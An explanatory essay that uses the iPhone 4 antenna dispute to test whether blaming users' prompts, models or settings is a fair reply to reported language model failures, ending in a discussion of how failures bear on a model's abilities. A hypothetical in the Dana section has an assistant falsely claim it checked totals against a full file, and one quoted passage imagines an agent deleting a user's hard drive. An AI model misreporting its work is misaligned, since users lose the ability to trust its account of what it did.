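# Whether "you're holding it wrong" is a fair reply to criticism of language model failures

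## The iPhone 4 antenna dispute and what a language model user controls

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing to predict what comes next, and products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use that ability to answer questions, write software and work through documents. These products fail, sometimes on tasks that look easy. When someone reports a failure in public, others often reply that the person used the product badly, for example by making a vague request, leaving out background or not using a better model that was available. This is the user-error reply, the claim that a reported failure came from how someone used the system rather than from the system itself. People who dislike the reply call it "you're holding it wrong", after a summer 2010 dispute over the antenna of Apple's iPhone 4.

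The dispute is a good place to start because its engineering questions have answers. Reviewers measured how holding the iPhone 4 and other phones affected their signal, so readers can check each claim Apple made in its defence.

### The gap in the steel band

Nearly all smartphones of the time had their antennas inside the case. Apple put the iPhone 4's antennas on the outside, as a stainless-steel band around the edge of the phone. AnandTech's review, *The Real Story on iPhone 4's Antenna*, describes two strips separated by a narrow black gap near the lower left corner. One strip ran from the bottom left corner to the top and served WiFi, Bluetooth and GPS. The longer strip ran around almost three quarters of the phone and carried calls and mobile data.

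Skin conducts electricity, so a bare hand over the gap joins the two strips. Engineers tune an antenna precisely to the frequencies it must receive, and connecting it to another piece of metal and a human body puts it out of tune. A hand is also mostly water, which absorbs radio waves, so holding any phone weakens its signal a little or a lot. The argument that followed was largely about which of these two effects people were seeing. In one odd reading from the review, gripping the bare phone improved its WiFi signal by 5 to 10 decibels, which shows that detuning was real, because absorption alone could not strengthen a signal.

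### Jobs's emails and the phrase he did not write

The iPhone 4 went on sale on 24 June 2010, and buyers immediately complained about its reception. Some wrote directly to Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, and passed his replies to technology blogs. One customer lost all reception when touching the steel band. Jobs replied, according to iClarified's *Steve Jobs on iPhone 4 Reception* (2010), "Just avoid holding it in that way." Another customer, Rory Sinclair, asked whether this might be a design flaw, and 9to5Mac published Jobs's answer: "Nope. Just don't hold it that way." Sinclair wrote back that he was right-handed and naturally held the phone that way to type a text message. Gizmodo's *Apple Acknowledges iPhone 4 Reception Issues, Says Don't Hold It Like That* reports that Jobs had told one reader that it was not a big issue and another that the cause was weak coverage, not the phone.

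In a formal statement the same day, Apple said that losing some reception when gripping a phone was "a fact of life for every wireless phone". It advised owners who noticed the effect to avoid covering both sides of the black strip in the lower left corner, or to buy a case.

None of these messages contains the words "you're holding it wrong". One early use of the phrase was aimed at Apple. *iPhone reception problem?* (Sarno and Milian, 2010) reported that jokers had collected dozens of images from Apple's promotional video, in which actors held the phone the way Apple now advised against, and captioned them "Apple, you're holding it wrong". Headline writers shortened Apple's advice to much the same words, and Firstpost's *Steve Jobs Says* put them in quotation marks as if Jobs had written them. By the time The Register (2012) covered the end of the dispute, the phrase had become its name.

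On 1 July the site Boy Genius Report added to the confusion by publishing a longer, forged exchange in which Jobs told an angry customer to calm down because it was just a phone. More than three dozen sites linked to it. *Apple PR* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2010) reported that an Apple spokesman denied on the record that Jobs had written any of it. A Virginia man had apparently tried to sell a similar exchange to another site two days before Boy Genius Report published its version. Jobs's genuine emails were curt, but they gave advice about how to hold the phone.

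### From the signal bars to the settlement

Apple changed its explanation in an open letter on 2 July (Apple, 2010). It conceded that some users saw the iPhone 4 lose four or five bars of signal when they covered the strip, "a far bigger drop than normal". It blamed the formula that turned signal strength into bars, which was "totally wrong" and often showed two bars too many. Apple said that people who saw this drop were probably already in places with a weak signal, and that a software update would correct the display.

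Consumer Reports, the American product-testing magazine, was by then trying to reproduce the fault. Its first attempts in the laboratory failed, but Mike Gikas, one of its editors, reproduced it at home over the weekend and described the result in *iPhone 4 signal debate rages; we experience signal loss in some calls* (2010). He held the phone in his left hand with normal pressure, with his palm over one gap and his little finger over the matching gap on the other side. The display fell from three or four bars to none in about five seconds. Because the bars themselves were in doubt, he also tested calls. Calls to the phone in that state repeatedly failed, and when he put his finger over the gap during a conversation, his colleague heard his voice break up before the call dropped. Gikas described these as informal tests by journalists and said they were not definitive.

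Consumer Reports published its laboratory result on 12 July. Its engineers had bought three iPhone 4s from separate shops and tested them in a chamber that shuts out radio signals, using a device that imitates a phone mast. Touching the gap weakened the signal by up to 20 decibels, according to the trade magazine CIO. The other phones tested on the same network did not show the problem. *Consumer Reports faults iPhone 4 antenna in test* (Mintz, 2010) quotes Gikas saying that this called into question Apple's claim of an optical illusion caused by software. Consumer Reports ranked the iPhone 4 first among smartphones but declined to recommend it.

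Four days later Jobs held a press conference, which Engadget's *Live from Apple's iPhone 4 press conference* (2010) recorded almost line by line. He played videos of a BlackBerry, an HTC and a Samsung phone losing signal bars when held. He said 0.55% of owners had called Apple's support line about reception, and 1.7% had returned the phone, compared with 6% for the earlier iPhone 3GS. The iPhone 4 dropped more calls than the 3GS, he said, but the difference was less than one per hundred. He said there was "no Antennagate", but promised every buyer a free case and a refund to anyone still unhappy.

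The blanket offer of free cases ended on 30 September. Consumer Reports still would not recommend the phone and objected to making owners seek out a remedy for a design flaw, according to a statement reproduced by MacRumors (2010). The magazine found the same antenna weakness in the Verizon version released the next year. Hsu (2011) wrote in *Apple iPhone 4 for Verizon has same antenna problem as AT&T version* that palming the phone, "a natural position", could trigger the problem within about 15 seconds.

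American buyers had sued in the meantime, and the parties settled in January 2012 for $15 or a free case per claimant. About 44,000 people claimed, at most 0.28% of those eligible. The parties said few people claimed because most owners already had a case. Judge Whyte (2012) approved the settlement in *Goodlick v. Apple, Inc* and remarked that it was not clear that the phone was legally "defective" or that every buyer had had trouble. No court ruled on the antenna, so the settlement is poor evidence for either side.

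### What the grip cost, in decibels

The measurements are much better evidence. Engineers measure signal strength in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt. The scale is logarithmic, so losing 10 decibels (dB) leaves a tenth of the power and losing 20 leaves a hundredth. A phone next to a mast would read about −51 dBm, and on the software of June 2010, −113 dBm was the weakest reading before the phone disconnected. AnandTech found a way to make the iPhone 4 show these numbers in place of bars, then moved one SIM card between three phones in the same spot and orientation. The figures below show the dB lost compared with a phone pinched only at its top and bottom, each averaged over at least six readings.

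| How the phone was held | iPhone 4 | iPhone 3GS | HTC Nexus One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cupped tightly | 24.6 | 14.3 | 17.7 |
| Held naturally | 19.8 | 1.9 | 10.7 |
| On an open palm | 9.2 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| Held naturally, in a case | 7.2 | 3.2 | 7.7 |

When held naturally, the iPhone 4 kept roughly 1/95 of its signal power, the Nexus One 1/12, and the iPhone 3GS nearly two thirds. These readings come from one hand on one phone of each kind, and radio signals drift. The 3GS lost slightly more signal in a case than out of one, which may be noise. But the 18 dB gap between the two iPhones is far too large to be drift, and Consumer Reports measured a similar loss for the iPhone 4 in a sealed chamber.

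What the loss did to a user depended on where that user stood. At one test site the phone read −89 dBm when nobody was touching it, and showed five bars. A tight grip took off 24 dB:

$$-89 - 24 = -113 \text{ dBm}$$

That is the bottom of the scale, and the bars disappeared one after another. When the reviewer, Brian Klug, squeezed the phone the same way at home, across the street from a mast, the signal fell to −83 dBm, which the software still showed as five bars. So one owner could post a video of a phone losing its signal while another gripped the same model as hard as possible and saw no bars disappear, and neither was lying or clumsy.

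Klug also found, in Apple's favour, that the iPhone 4 worked at signal levels where the 3GS had been close to useless. He drove around for a day with the phone cupped in his hand, mostly at −113 dBm, and could not make it drop a call. In a follow-up article, *The iPhone 4 Redux*, Klug and Shimpi (2010) described a long conversation on the iPhone 4 at −120 dBm (a software update had by then extended the scale downwards), whereas a 3GS lost its call within a minute at −115. They admitted that this was hardly a scientific comparison. Anand Shimpi, who had poor coverage at his desk, sometimes lost the signal there entirely when he held the phone to type. He had the problem less than a tenth of the time, but often enough that he had to think about how he held the phone. The antenna improved reception where the signal was weak, but made it worse when a user touched one particular spot.

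### Three defences, and what was true in each

By mid-July, Apple had offered three defences: users should change their grip, every phone had the same problem, and the signal display was misleading. Each contained some truth, but people tend to merge them when they repeat the story.

Resting the phone on an open palm cut the signal loss from 19.8 dB to 9.2, and a case cut it to 7.2. Jobs's email was therefore correct as advice to someone about to make a call. It failed as an answer to Sinclair's question of whether the design was at fault, because the grip it warned against was the ordinary one. The Christian Science Monitor's *iPhone 4 reception problems caused by holding it wrong, says Apple* pointed out that Jobs had held the phone that way himself at the launch event. A maker can hardly call a grip misuse when its own demonstrations show it, and a lawyer would say that the use was foreseeable.

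Every phone loses signal when held. When cupped tightly, the iPhone 3GS lost 14.3 dB and the Nexus One lost 17.7 dB. Gruber (2010), a writer often sympathetic to Apple, noted that the company's website had a video of a 3GS losing as many bars as an iPhone 4. But the complaint was about a spot that one finger could bridge, which only the iPhone 4 had. Weintraub (2010), in *How Steve Jobs turned a finger spot into a death grip*, pointed out that the press conference had shifted the discussion from that spot to a grip around the whole phone, which weakens the signal on all phones. Ryan Block, a journalist there, asked about this difference. Apple's head of hardware replied that a touch weakens the signal and a full grip weakens it more, which is true but doesn't explain why a touch should matter so much on this phone.

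Klug and Shimpi separated the effect of skin touching the metal from the effect of the hand's presence. When they wrapped the steel band in thin insulating tape and cupped the phone again, the loss fell from 24.6 dB to 16.6 dB. With a latex glove on the hand and no tape, it was 14.7 dB. So roughly 8 to 10 dB of the worst case came from skin contact, and the rest from the hand being there. That remainder is about what the other two phones lost in a tight grip, so "every phone does this" was a fair account of perhaps 15 of the 24 dB.

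The signal display was misleading. Under the old formula, everything from −51 down to about −99 dBm counted as five bars, and the other four bars shared the narrow range below. A phone could therefore show full strength when a small further drop in signal would remove most of its bars. The corrected software spread the bars out, so the same 24 dB loss removed two bars instead of all five, although the loss itself was unchanged. In its letter of 2 July, Apple had explained why the drop looked so sudden. To that extent the alarm was an artifact of the measuring device, a kind of error that tests of language models also produce. But Apple had not explained Gikas's broken calls, or why the 3GS, which used the same faulty formula, had not caused the same outcry.

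The natural hold and the comparison with other phones together decide the matter. If the signal had collapsed only under a painful squeeze, "don't do that" would have been a complete answer. If all three phones had lost 20 dB in a relaxed hand, the complaint would have been about mobile phones in 2010 and not about Apple's. Neither was the case. Jobs's statistics limit the complaint against Apple but don't refute it. They suggest that most owners, most of the time, had enough signal to spare. But averages over three million phones are a poor guide to what happened where the signal was only −96 dBm, and AT&T would not release the total number of dropped calls, so nobody outside could tell whether one more per hundred was a large increase or a small one. Jobs guessed, without proof, as he admitted, that the difference arose because more than 80% of 3GS buyers had left the shop with a case and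 only 20% of iPhone 4 buyers had. If he was right, the extra dropped calls came from people touching the exposed metal with their bare hands.

### The counterpart of the grip

A language model user controls several things that affect the answer, as an iPhone 4 user controlled whether their hand covered the antenna. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The answer therefore depends on what the model learned in training and on the text it receives.

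The prompt is the part of that text the user writes. The context is everything the model can read when it answers, including standing instructions from the company that runs the product, the earlier conversation, attached files, and web search results. Suppose someone attaches a forty-page lease and asks when the tenant may leave. The question is the prompt, and the lease is supposed to be in the context. If the user forgot to attach the side letter that changed the notice period, no model could give the right date.

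Users can also choose which model to use. Companies sell several at once, and a cheap, fast one may misread a lease that a more expensive one reads correctly. Many products let users set how long the model reasons before it answers, and programmers can often cap the length of the output or adjust how randomly the model picks tokens.

The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory, and applies the settings. In the example, it converts the lease from a PDF to text. If forty pages are too many, it may also pass along only the passages that look relevant. If it leaves out the page with the break clause, the user still sees a file icon on the screen and reasonably believes that the model has the whole document.

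The comparison with a phone is imperfect because language model users control less of what affects the result, and some control less than others. An iPhone 4 owner had complete control of the grip and could see the black strip that marked the sensitive spot. Someone typing into a chat window controls the prompt and the attachments, perhaps the model, and very little of the harness. A programmer who calls the model directly controls nearly all of the harness. Two people can therefore send identical words to what both call the same model and still be using quite different systems.

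### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Even with everything held fixed, the answer may change from one attempt to the next, because the software usually draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Say the model gives three candidates for the next word probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The likeliest word will come up six times in ten, and one time in ten the answer will start down the least likely path, with every later word building on it. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leader. At temperature $T$ the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

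$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With $T = 0.5$, the three words have probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. With $T = 2$, they have probabilities of about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the top word approaches 1. Even then, two runs can differ, because servers process many requests together and tiny rounding differences can change which word ranks first when two are nearly tied.

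The same prompt can also produce different answers because the context or the model has changed, rather than by chance. The product may draw on earlier conversations for one user and not for another, a web search may return different pages from one day to the next, and the company may have updated the model or its instructions without changing the model's name in the menu.

Chance alone can start an argument. If a model answers a certain question correctly 80% of the time and a hundred people each ask it once in the same words, about twenty will get a wrong answer. If each of the twenty complains and a different defender retries the question for each complaint, about sixteen defenders will get the right answer and may sincerely say that it works for them. Some will have reworded the prompt first and will credit their success to that, even though resending the original would have worked just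 as often.

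## What the reply asserts and who makes it

When Steve Jobs told an iPhone 4 owner not to hold the phone that way, the advice worked, but it didn't answer the question about the design. People who reply to complaints about language models often run advice and defence together in the same way. Someone who says "you prompted it badly" may want to improve the prompt, dismiss the complaint, or both. Getting from the prompt to the dismissal takes four claims:

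1. Another way of using the model would have succeeded.
2. So the model has the ability that the critic said it lacked.
3. The user could have known to use it that way, and should have.
4. So the criticism fails.

A defender may state only the first claim, perhaps by posting a good answer to the same question, and leave readers to infer the rest. But each claim can be true when the next is false, as an invented example shows.

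### Dana's payment dates

Dana keeps the accounts of a small British charity. She gives a coding assistant a file of payments and asks for a program that adds them up by month. In the file, 4 March appears as 04/03/2026, but the program treats the first number as the month and counts that payment in April. If the first number is above 12, the program swaps the two, so 25/03/2026 is handled correctly and nothing crashes. Dana notices that the totals are wrong and posts that the assistant can't work out a file's date format. Someone replies that she should have said the dates were British.

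The defender adds "the day comes first" to her prompt, and the new program gets every total right, so a different prompt would have worked. But 25/03/2026 can only be a day in March, and the file contains dozens of dates like it, so a careful programmer could have worked out the order without asking. The defender's prompt supplied the date order that Dana said the model couldn't find. Its success shows that the model can follow a stated date order, which Dana never denied.

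Now suppose that the model can find the order by itself nearly every time it sees the whole file. Dana attached the whole file, but the assistant's harness passed on only the first ten rows to save money, and those payments all fell in the first days of a month. Nothing on her screen showed this, so she couldn't have known what to do differently.

Or suppose a clear notice did ask her to describe the date format because the model would see only ten rows, and she ignored it. Then she should have known better, and her post about date formats was unfair. But if the assistant also told her that it had checked its totals against the full file, she has a second complaint, because that statement was false however careless she was.

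### Six forms of the reply

People who give this reply blame different things: a bad prompt, missing context, an old or free model, the wrong settings, an unsuitable task or inflated expectations.

A writer for the electronics site Hackaday tried an AI coding assistant for the first time and reported poor results. Readers replied that the prompts, the model and the product were all wrong. Hackaday's *Revisiting Using AI Coding Assistants* (2026) responds to their points. To address the complaint about prompts, the writer looked up the instructions that LiveBench, a public benchmark, gives to models. They include a full specification and three worked examples, and the writer concluded that anyone who had to supply all that might as well write the code. The objection is partly right, because a prompt can work and still take more effort to write than it saves, although a benchmark needs far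 more precision than most everyday requests.

The weak model the writer had used, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72% for coding on LiveBench, against nearly 84% for the leader. The writer thought the gap hardly mattered, but a daily user would notice 28 failures per hundred tasks instead of 16. LiveBench's coding tasks were all in Python, though, and the writer uses almost every language except Python, so the scores are limited evidence here. Giving the original task to a stronger model would have been a better test. The writer more or less acknowledged this but had not yet run it, and still kept the original conclusion.

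Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, compared judging AI by the free version of ChatGPT to judging smartphones by a flip phone. Shumer runs a company that sells AI writing tools, but he conceded that anyone who tried ChatGPT in 2023 or early 2024 and found it unimpressive was right. He also told readers to look in the settings, because the apps "often default to a faster, dumber model". The advice is useful, but it is a weak defence because the company chooses the default. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about these tools, described a similar case in April. ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the rest of the product, although people naturally expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest one. A person who mocked its mistakes was judging the wrong model but had little reason to suspect it.

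Missing context is often the soundest explanation for a failure, since a model can't use a fact that nobody gave it. Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, prefers the term "context engineering" to "prompt engineering". In a post quoted by Willison (2025), he defined it as providing "all the context for the task to be plausibly solvable by the LLM". By that standard, a model shouldn't be blamed for failing a task that its context left unsolvable. But someone still has to decide who should have supplied the missing fact, which in Dana's case the harness had dropped.

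In *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, Ptacek (2025) gave an example of an unsuitable task. He suggested that people who say language models can't code often mean that the models can't write Rust, a demanding programming language. He worked mostly in Go and found them excellent at it. *Why people suck at using LLMs*, an essay on a programmer's blog, illustrates inflated expectations by describing users who type four words, expect a new operating system kernel and then complain about its architecture. Neither defence requires the model to have the disputed ability, and Ptacek more or less grants that it doesn't. The remaining dispute is whether the critic was right to expect that ability.

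### Microsoft's customers and ChatGPT

In 2024, Microsoft employees blamed customer complaints about Microsoft 365 Copilot on some users' poor prompts. Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Excel and other office programs, had gone on sale to businesses the previous November. Quartz, summarising a report in Business Insider, quoted an unnamed employee who said that every new customer compared it with ChatGPT and asked, "Aren't you guys using the same technology?" Tech.co's article *Microsoft* quoted a source at the company as saying, "It's a copilot, not an autopilot, you have to work with it." Microsoft hired a partner company to make training videos.

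The comparison with ChatGPT counts against this explanation. Vague prompts should hurt ChatGPT too, so bad prompting can explain why both products give poor answers, but it can't by itself explain why one does worse than the other for the same user. Tech.co made this point, presuming that customers had typed the same prompts into both. The test of three phones in one hand relied on the same reasoning but had readings to support it, whereas nobody published the prompts in this case.

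The employees could have given better explanations. Some customers expected Copilot to work with old versions of Microsoft's programs. Others, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft says ChatGPT isn't better than Copilot AI*, confused the work version, which draws on a company's own documents, with the web version, which searches the internet. A customer who asked ChatGPT for a general explanation and Copilot for a summary of last week's meetings was comparing two different jobs. Copilot may also have needed a different style of prompt. But apart from the old software, these explanations point to the harness or to how Microsoft had described the product, and a video on prompt writing would do little to fix either.

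The evidence against Copilot is also weak. Quartz reported that feedback was mostly positive. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft reportedly 'struggling' to convince companies to buy Copilot* describes employees who kept using ChatGPT after their firms paid for Copilot, but habit could explain that just as well as a difference in quality. Stronger evidence comes from another Windows Central article, in which an insider admitted to "a gap between the ambitious vision and what users are actually experiencing".

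### "Skill issue"

Video game players say "skill issue" to taunt someone who loses and blames the game. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, used the phrase about himself. He posted that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He thought he could be ten times more powerful if he combined the past year's tools properly, and failing to do so felt "decidedly like skill issue" (quoted in Manrubia, *Back to the starting line*, 2025). The things he felt he had to master included prompts, contexts, memory, permissions, plugins, hooks and slash commands (reprinted in Ramblings of Software Craftsman, *Karpathy*, 2026).

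In March 2026, Karpathy went further on the podcast No Priors, discussing agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves using tools such as a command line. He said that when agents fail, it feels to a large extent like a skill issue. "It's not that the capability is not there", he said, but that the user hasn't found a way to string together what is available. He suggested that the file of instructions might not have been good enough. Karpathy assumes the ability exists without having a successful attempt to point to. That assumption may help someone who is trying to improve, but it isn't evidence that the ability exists.

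Karpathy's remarks are also hard to use against critics. He described directing agents for sixteen hours a day, and *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reported that he had delegated nearly all his programming to them. If he still lacks the skill after that much practice, an accountant who tries an agent for an afternoon is hardly at fault for lacking it.

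Others have directed the phrase at fellow programmers. Ptacek wrote "skills issue!" about programmers who can't cope with reading the repetitive code that models produce. He also wrote that "LLMs only produce shitty code if you let them". This is a reasonable rule about who is responsible for the code a company ships, and he stressed that programmers had always had that duty, but it leaves out the model's part in producing bad code. Steve Krouse was already mocking the habit of blaming the user in May 2025. In a passage that Willison (2025) posted, he described "hype coding", in which people put any limitation down to a skill issue or expect next week's release to solve it.

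Defenders also disagree about when the tools became good enough for the reply to be fair. In June 2025 Ptacek told readers who had failed with language models six months earlier that they weren't doing what serious users did. But Karpathy wrote in early 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December", in a post quoted by Willison (2026). If Karpathy is right, many critics in the autumn of 2025 had a point, and people who told them to work on their prompts were mistaken. Karpathy had been a sceptic in October 2025. According to The Decoder, he attributed his change of mind to models that had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence".

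The programmer James Bennett drew a harsher lesson in *Let's talk about LLMs* (2026). He says defenders answer each unfavourable study by claiming that newer models or newer ways of working have fixed the problem. Each claim that the real breakthrough has now arrived implies that the earlier ones were premature, so he asks why anyone should believe the latest. This is a good reason to ask for evidence each time, but it doesn't show that the latest claim is false. A run of premature claims can end with a true one, as Karpathy thinks it did in December 2025.

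### Compilers, Vim and pair programming

The claim that powerful tools take practice is a better defence than any taunt. *Why people suck at using LLMs* compares coding agents with compilers, which turn a programmer's code into something a machine can run, and with Vim, a text editor whose keyboard commands baffle beginners. The essay argues that nobody would mock the advice to learn Vim's commands before judging it, and that programmers expect to slow down while they learn a new tool. It says users of coding agents have to learn to describe a program at the right level of detail, discuss a plan with the model before it writes any code, and have it write a specification and tests to check the work against. The author isn't surprised that developers struggle to brief a model, since most of them are notoriously bad at writing documentation.

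In *Is Successful Agentic Coding a Delusion?*, Avdi Grimm compares the dispute with an older one. In the mid-2000s he wrote tests before code and spent nearly all his time programming in pairs, while large groups of programmers insisted that nobody worked that way. He now hears that nobody gets value from coding agents, although in the past year he has used them to deliver more code than he ever thought possible, much of it among his best. He relies on reviews, strict tests and automatic checks that block bad code, and he found little use for accepting whatever the agent writes. He discloses that he is building a course on the subject.

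One real success refutes the claim that nobody succeeds, but it doesn't show what usually happens. Grimm accepts reports that many organisations aren't benefiting from AI coding. A colleague suggested to him that these techniques can't succeed in some workplaces, and he thinks she may be right. If so, the tool is less to blame for those failures, but this gives little support to the user-error reply, because a developer in such a workplace isn't making a mistake that better prompting would fix.

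Some evidence besides testimony suggests that using language models well is a learnable skill. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) cites a March report in which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, found that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. But people whose first attempts go well are more likely to continue, so success may also lead to experience.

The comparison with Vim is weakest when a defender uses it to explain a particular failure. A wrong key in Vim does the same thing every time, and the manual explains what it does, so a learner can usually tell a personal mistake from a fault in the program. A language model may answer the same prompt differently tomorrow, and no manual lists the wordings that work. The analogy supports the view that using a model well probably takes skill, but it doesn't show that a lack of skill caused a particular failure. The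 essay also limits its argument to coding agents, which it calls a tool for software engineers and not a consumer product. A defender can't simply extend that argument to a chatbot that a company offers to everyone, and Bennett points out that the demand for skill is hard to reconcile with the promise that anyone can now make software.

### Glyph's rule against "just"

Glyph Lefkowitz, a programmer and critic of language models who publishes under his first name, has heard this advice often enough to ban it from arguments with him. In *How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must* (Glyph, 2026), he forbids people to tell him to "just" use a better model, an agent, a more recent version or a favourite prompting trick. He doesn't urge anyone else to adopt the rule.

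Glyph had explained his frustration the previous June in *I Think I'm Done Thinking About genAI For Now*, where he described how the advice escalates with each failure. If he gets a bad result from a free model, he should have paid. If ChatGPT fails, he should have used Claude, and if a chatbot fails, he needs an agent. If the agent deletes his hard drive, he supposes he should have built his own security system around it. "What configuration, exactly," he asked, would allow him to make a categorical claim? The question is fair, because no failure can refute a defender who never says which setup would count as a valid test.

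Glyph's own position has the same gap. In that essay he admitted to "woefully little experience" with the tools and said that people he respected told him the paid versions were good and the free ones bad. His reasons for not trying them included their energy use and the legal risk to other people's projects. Those may be good reasons not to use a product, but they aren't evidence of how well it works, so the advice he has banned might have been correct.

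Glyph also rejects success stories, because a picture of a jackpot doesn't refute the claim that players lose money on slot machines on average. He is right that a single success is little evidence about the average. But a slot machine's payout doesn't depend on the player's skill, and the two sides disagree about whether a language model's results depend on the user's. Glyph is still willing to hear an anecdote if the teller explains how they allowed for their own biases and measured what they could.

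### "Oh, so I'm holding it wrong?"

Critics have their own way of ending the conversation. When someone suggests a different approach, they ask, "oh, so I'm holding it wrong?" *Why people suck at using LLMs* calls this a thought-terminating cliché, a stock phrase that stops people from thinking any further. The author's answer to the question is "yes", but the allusion to Apple makes that answer almost impossible to give. Anyone who says it sounds like a company defending a faulty phone. (The essay remembers Apple's advice as a condescending advertisement, when it came in emails and a formal statement.)

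Critics who use "you're holding it wrong" as a retort imply that the language model is at fault, as the iPhone 4 was. Critics of the iPhone 4 needed measurements to show that. A critic of a language model may have comparable evidence, but the phrase doesn't supply it. Critics can use it to dismiss a correct diagnosis as easily as a lazy insult, without trying the suggestion. Defenders can likewise use "skill issue" to dismiss a criticism without checking it.

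One reader commenting on the Hackaday article used the phrase more thoughtfully. The reader had let Claude write a program that turns a drawing into a mould for a ceramic mug, hadn't reviewed every change, and now depended on Claude to change code that it understood far better than the reader did. The reader admitted feeling guilty of "holding it wrong", but was beginning to suspect that the tool "doesn't have a handle-shaped bit in the first place".

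### Victim-blaming, true Scotsmen and troubleshooting

The user-error reply is different from victim-blaming, though some critics would call it that. Victim-blaming means holding someone responsible for a harm that another party inflicted or should have prevented. Someone who says that a prompt left out a date format is making a claim about causes, which may be true, and often nobody has been harmed. The reply becomes victim-blaming when a product does damage, such as deleting a user's files, and a defender uses the user's small mistake to excuse a maker who could have guarded against it.

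The reply is sometimes, but not always, a case of the "no true Scotsman" fallacy. The name comes from a story about a man who says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge, meets one who does, and answers that no *true* Scotsman would. He protects his claim by changing what it means. A defender does the same by saying that good prompts get good results and then calling a prompt bad only because its result was bad. But a defender who says beforehand what a good prompt must contain has made a claim that can be shown to be wrong. Glyph's ladder of advice comes close to the fallacy, though a paid model really can differ from a free one, and each piece of advice might prove true if someone tested it.

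Honest troubleshooting can use the same words as the user-error reply, but the helper proposes a change, expects a particular result and doesn't treat the original complaint as refuted. Armin Ronacher (2025) showed similar restraint when he answered Glyph in *GenAI Criticism and Moral Quandaries*, saying that his own results had improved as he learned to use the tools and declining to speculate about why Glyph's had been so poor. Dan Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, gives an example of advice that a doubter could check. He had recommended using models for fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. One sceptic reread his post, remained very dubious, tried it with Claude anyway and found several kinds of bug worth fixing.

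## What a failure shows about a model's abilities

A defender who posts a good answer to someone else's failed question usually expects readers to conclude that the model had the ability all along. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about machine learning, gave a general argument for this conclusion in 2020. He had been testing GPT-3, an OpenAI model that continued whatever text it received, and had many times taken a failure that somebody reported and got a right answer by changing the prompt or the settings. His principle was that sampling a model's answers can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A critic who had tried only one prompt couldn't know whether another would work.

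### One success and ten failures

Branwen compared testing a model to giving a child an IQ test. A child can hardly get a top score by accident but can easily get a low one on purpose, so a low score from a child who dislikes the examiner is nearly worthless as evidence of ability. GPT-3 could likewise fail because the prompt was vague or contained too few examples, or because random sampling picked a bad token. A right answer to a hard question is better evidence of the model's abilities because it is harder to get by accident.

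A right answer proves less the more easily luck could produce it. Luck is a poor explanation when a model correctly multiplies two four-digit numbers, but a good one when it gets a yes-or-no question right on the third try. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of writing any correct answer, but nobody would say that it knows any of them. So even the first half of Branwen's principle requires a repeatable success.

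The second half is logically true, but people can easily misread it to mean that failures are no evidence of what a model can't do. Branwen was willing to consider that a model couldn't do a task once he had ruled out the usual causes of failure, including a bad prompt, a context too short for the task and unlucky sampling. He also looked at the probabilities behind the answers. When he tried to teach GPT-3 parity (whether a count is odd or even) by giving it examples, the probabilities of the two possible answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added. If the model had learned anything about the task, the probability of the right answer should have risen at least a little.

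Repeated failure is strong evidence when the attempts were good ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out how far a run of negative results should move an observer's opinion. Kaur was writing about safety tests, but the arithmetic is general. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds if the model has the ability, and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds by luck if the model doesn't. After $n$ independent failures, the odds that the model has the ability change by the factor

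$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Suppose that a model without the ability never succeeds by luck, so $q_0 = 0$, and that a model with it succeeds on 30% of competent attempts. Ten failures then multiply the odds that the model has the ability by $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.03. Someone who started at even odds should now think there is about a 3% chance that it does. If the attempts were so poor that each had only a 1% chance of working, ten failures would multiply the odds by 0.90, and that person should hardly change their mind. Neither factor reaches zero, however many failures there are, so the failures never prove that the model lacks the ability.

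The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. If a lease is missing from the context, a model will fail all ten rewordings of a question about it, and those ten failures provide little more evidence than one. A critic who wants repeated failures to count as evidence has to vary the other possible causes, not just the wording.

The same arithmetic applies to defenders. A defender who says that any decent prompt would have worked has set $q_1$ high, so a handful of failures with decent prompts is serious evidence against the claim. If the defender instead says that only a rare, carefully built prompt works, failures prove little about the model's ability, but the defender has conceded that most people will fail.

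### Babies, a chimpanzee and nine neural networks

A failure alone doesn't show whether a system lacks an ability or has it but failed to use it. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense, while a person who can't follow a sentence of Mandarin usually doesn't know Mandarin. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urged researchers to apply the distinction to machines.

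Researchers test whether a failure shows a missing ability by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on something. They had some grasp of gravity, but their poor hand control had hidden it during play.

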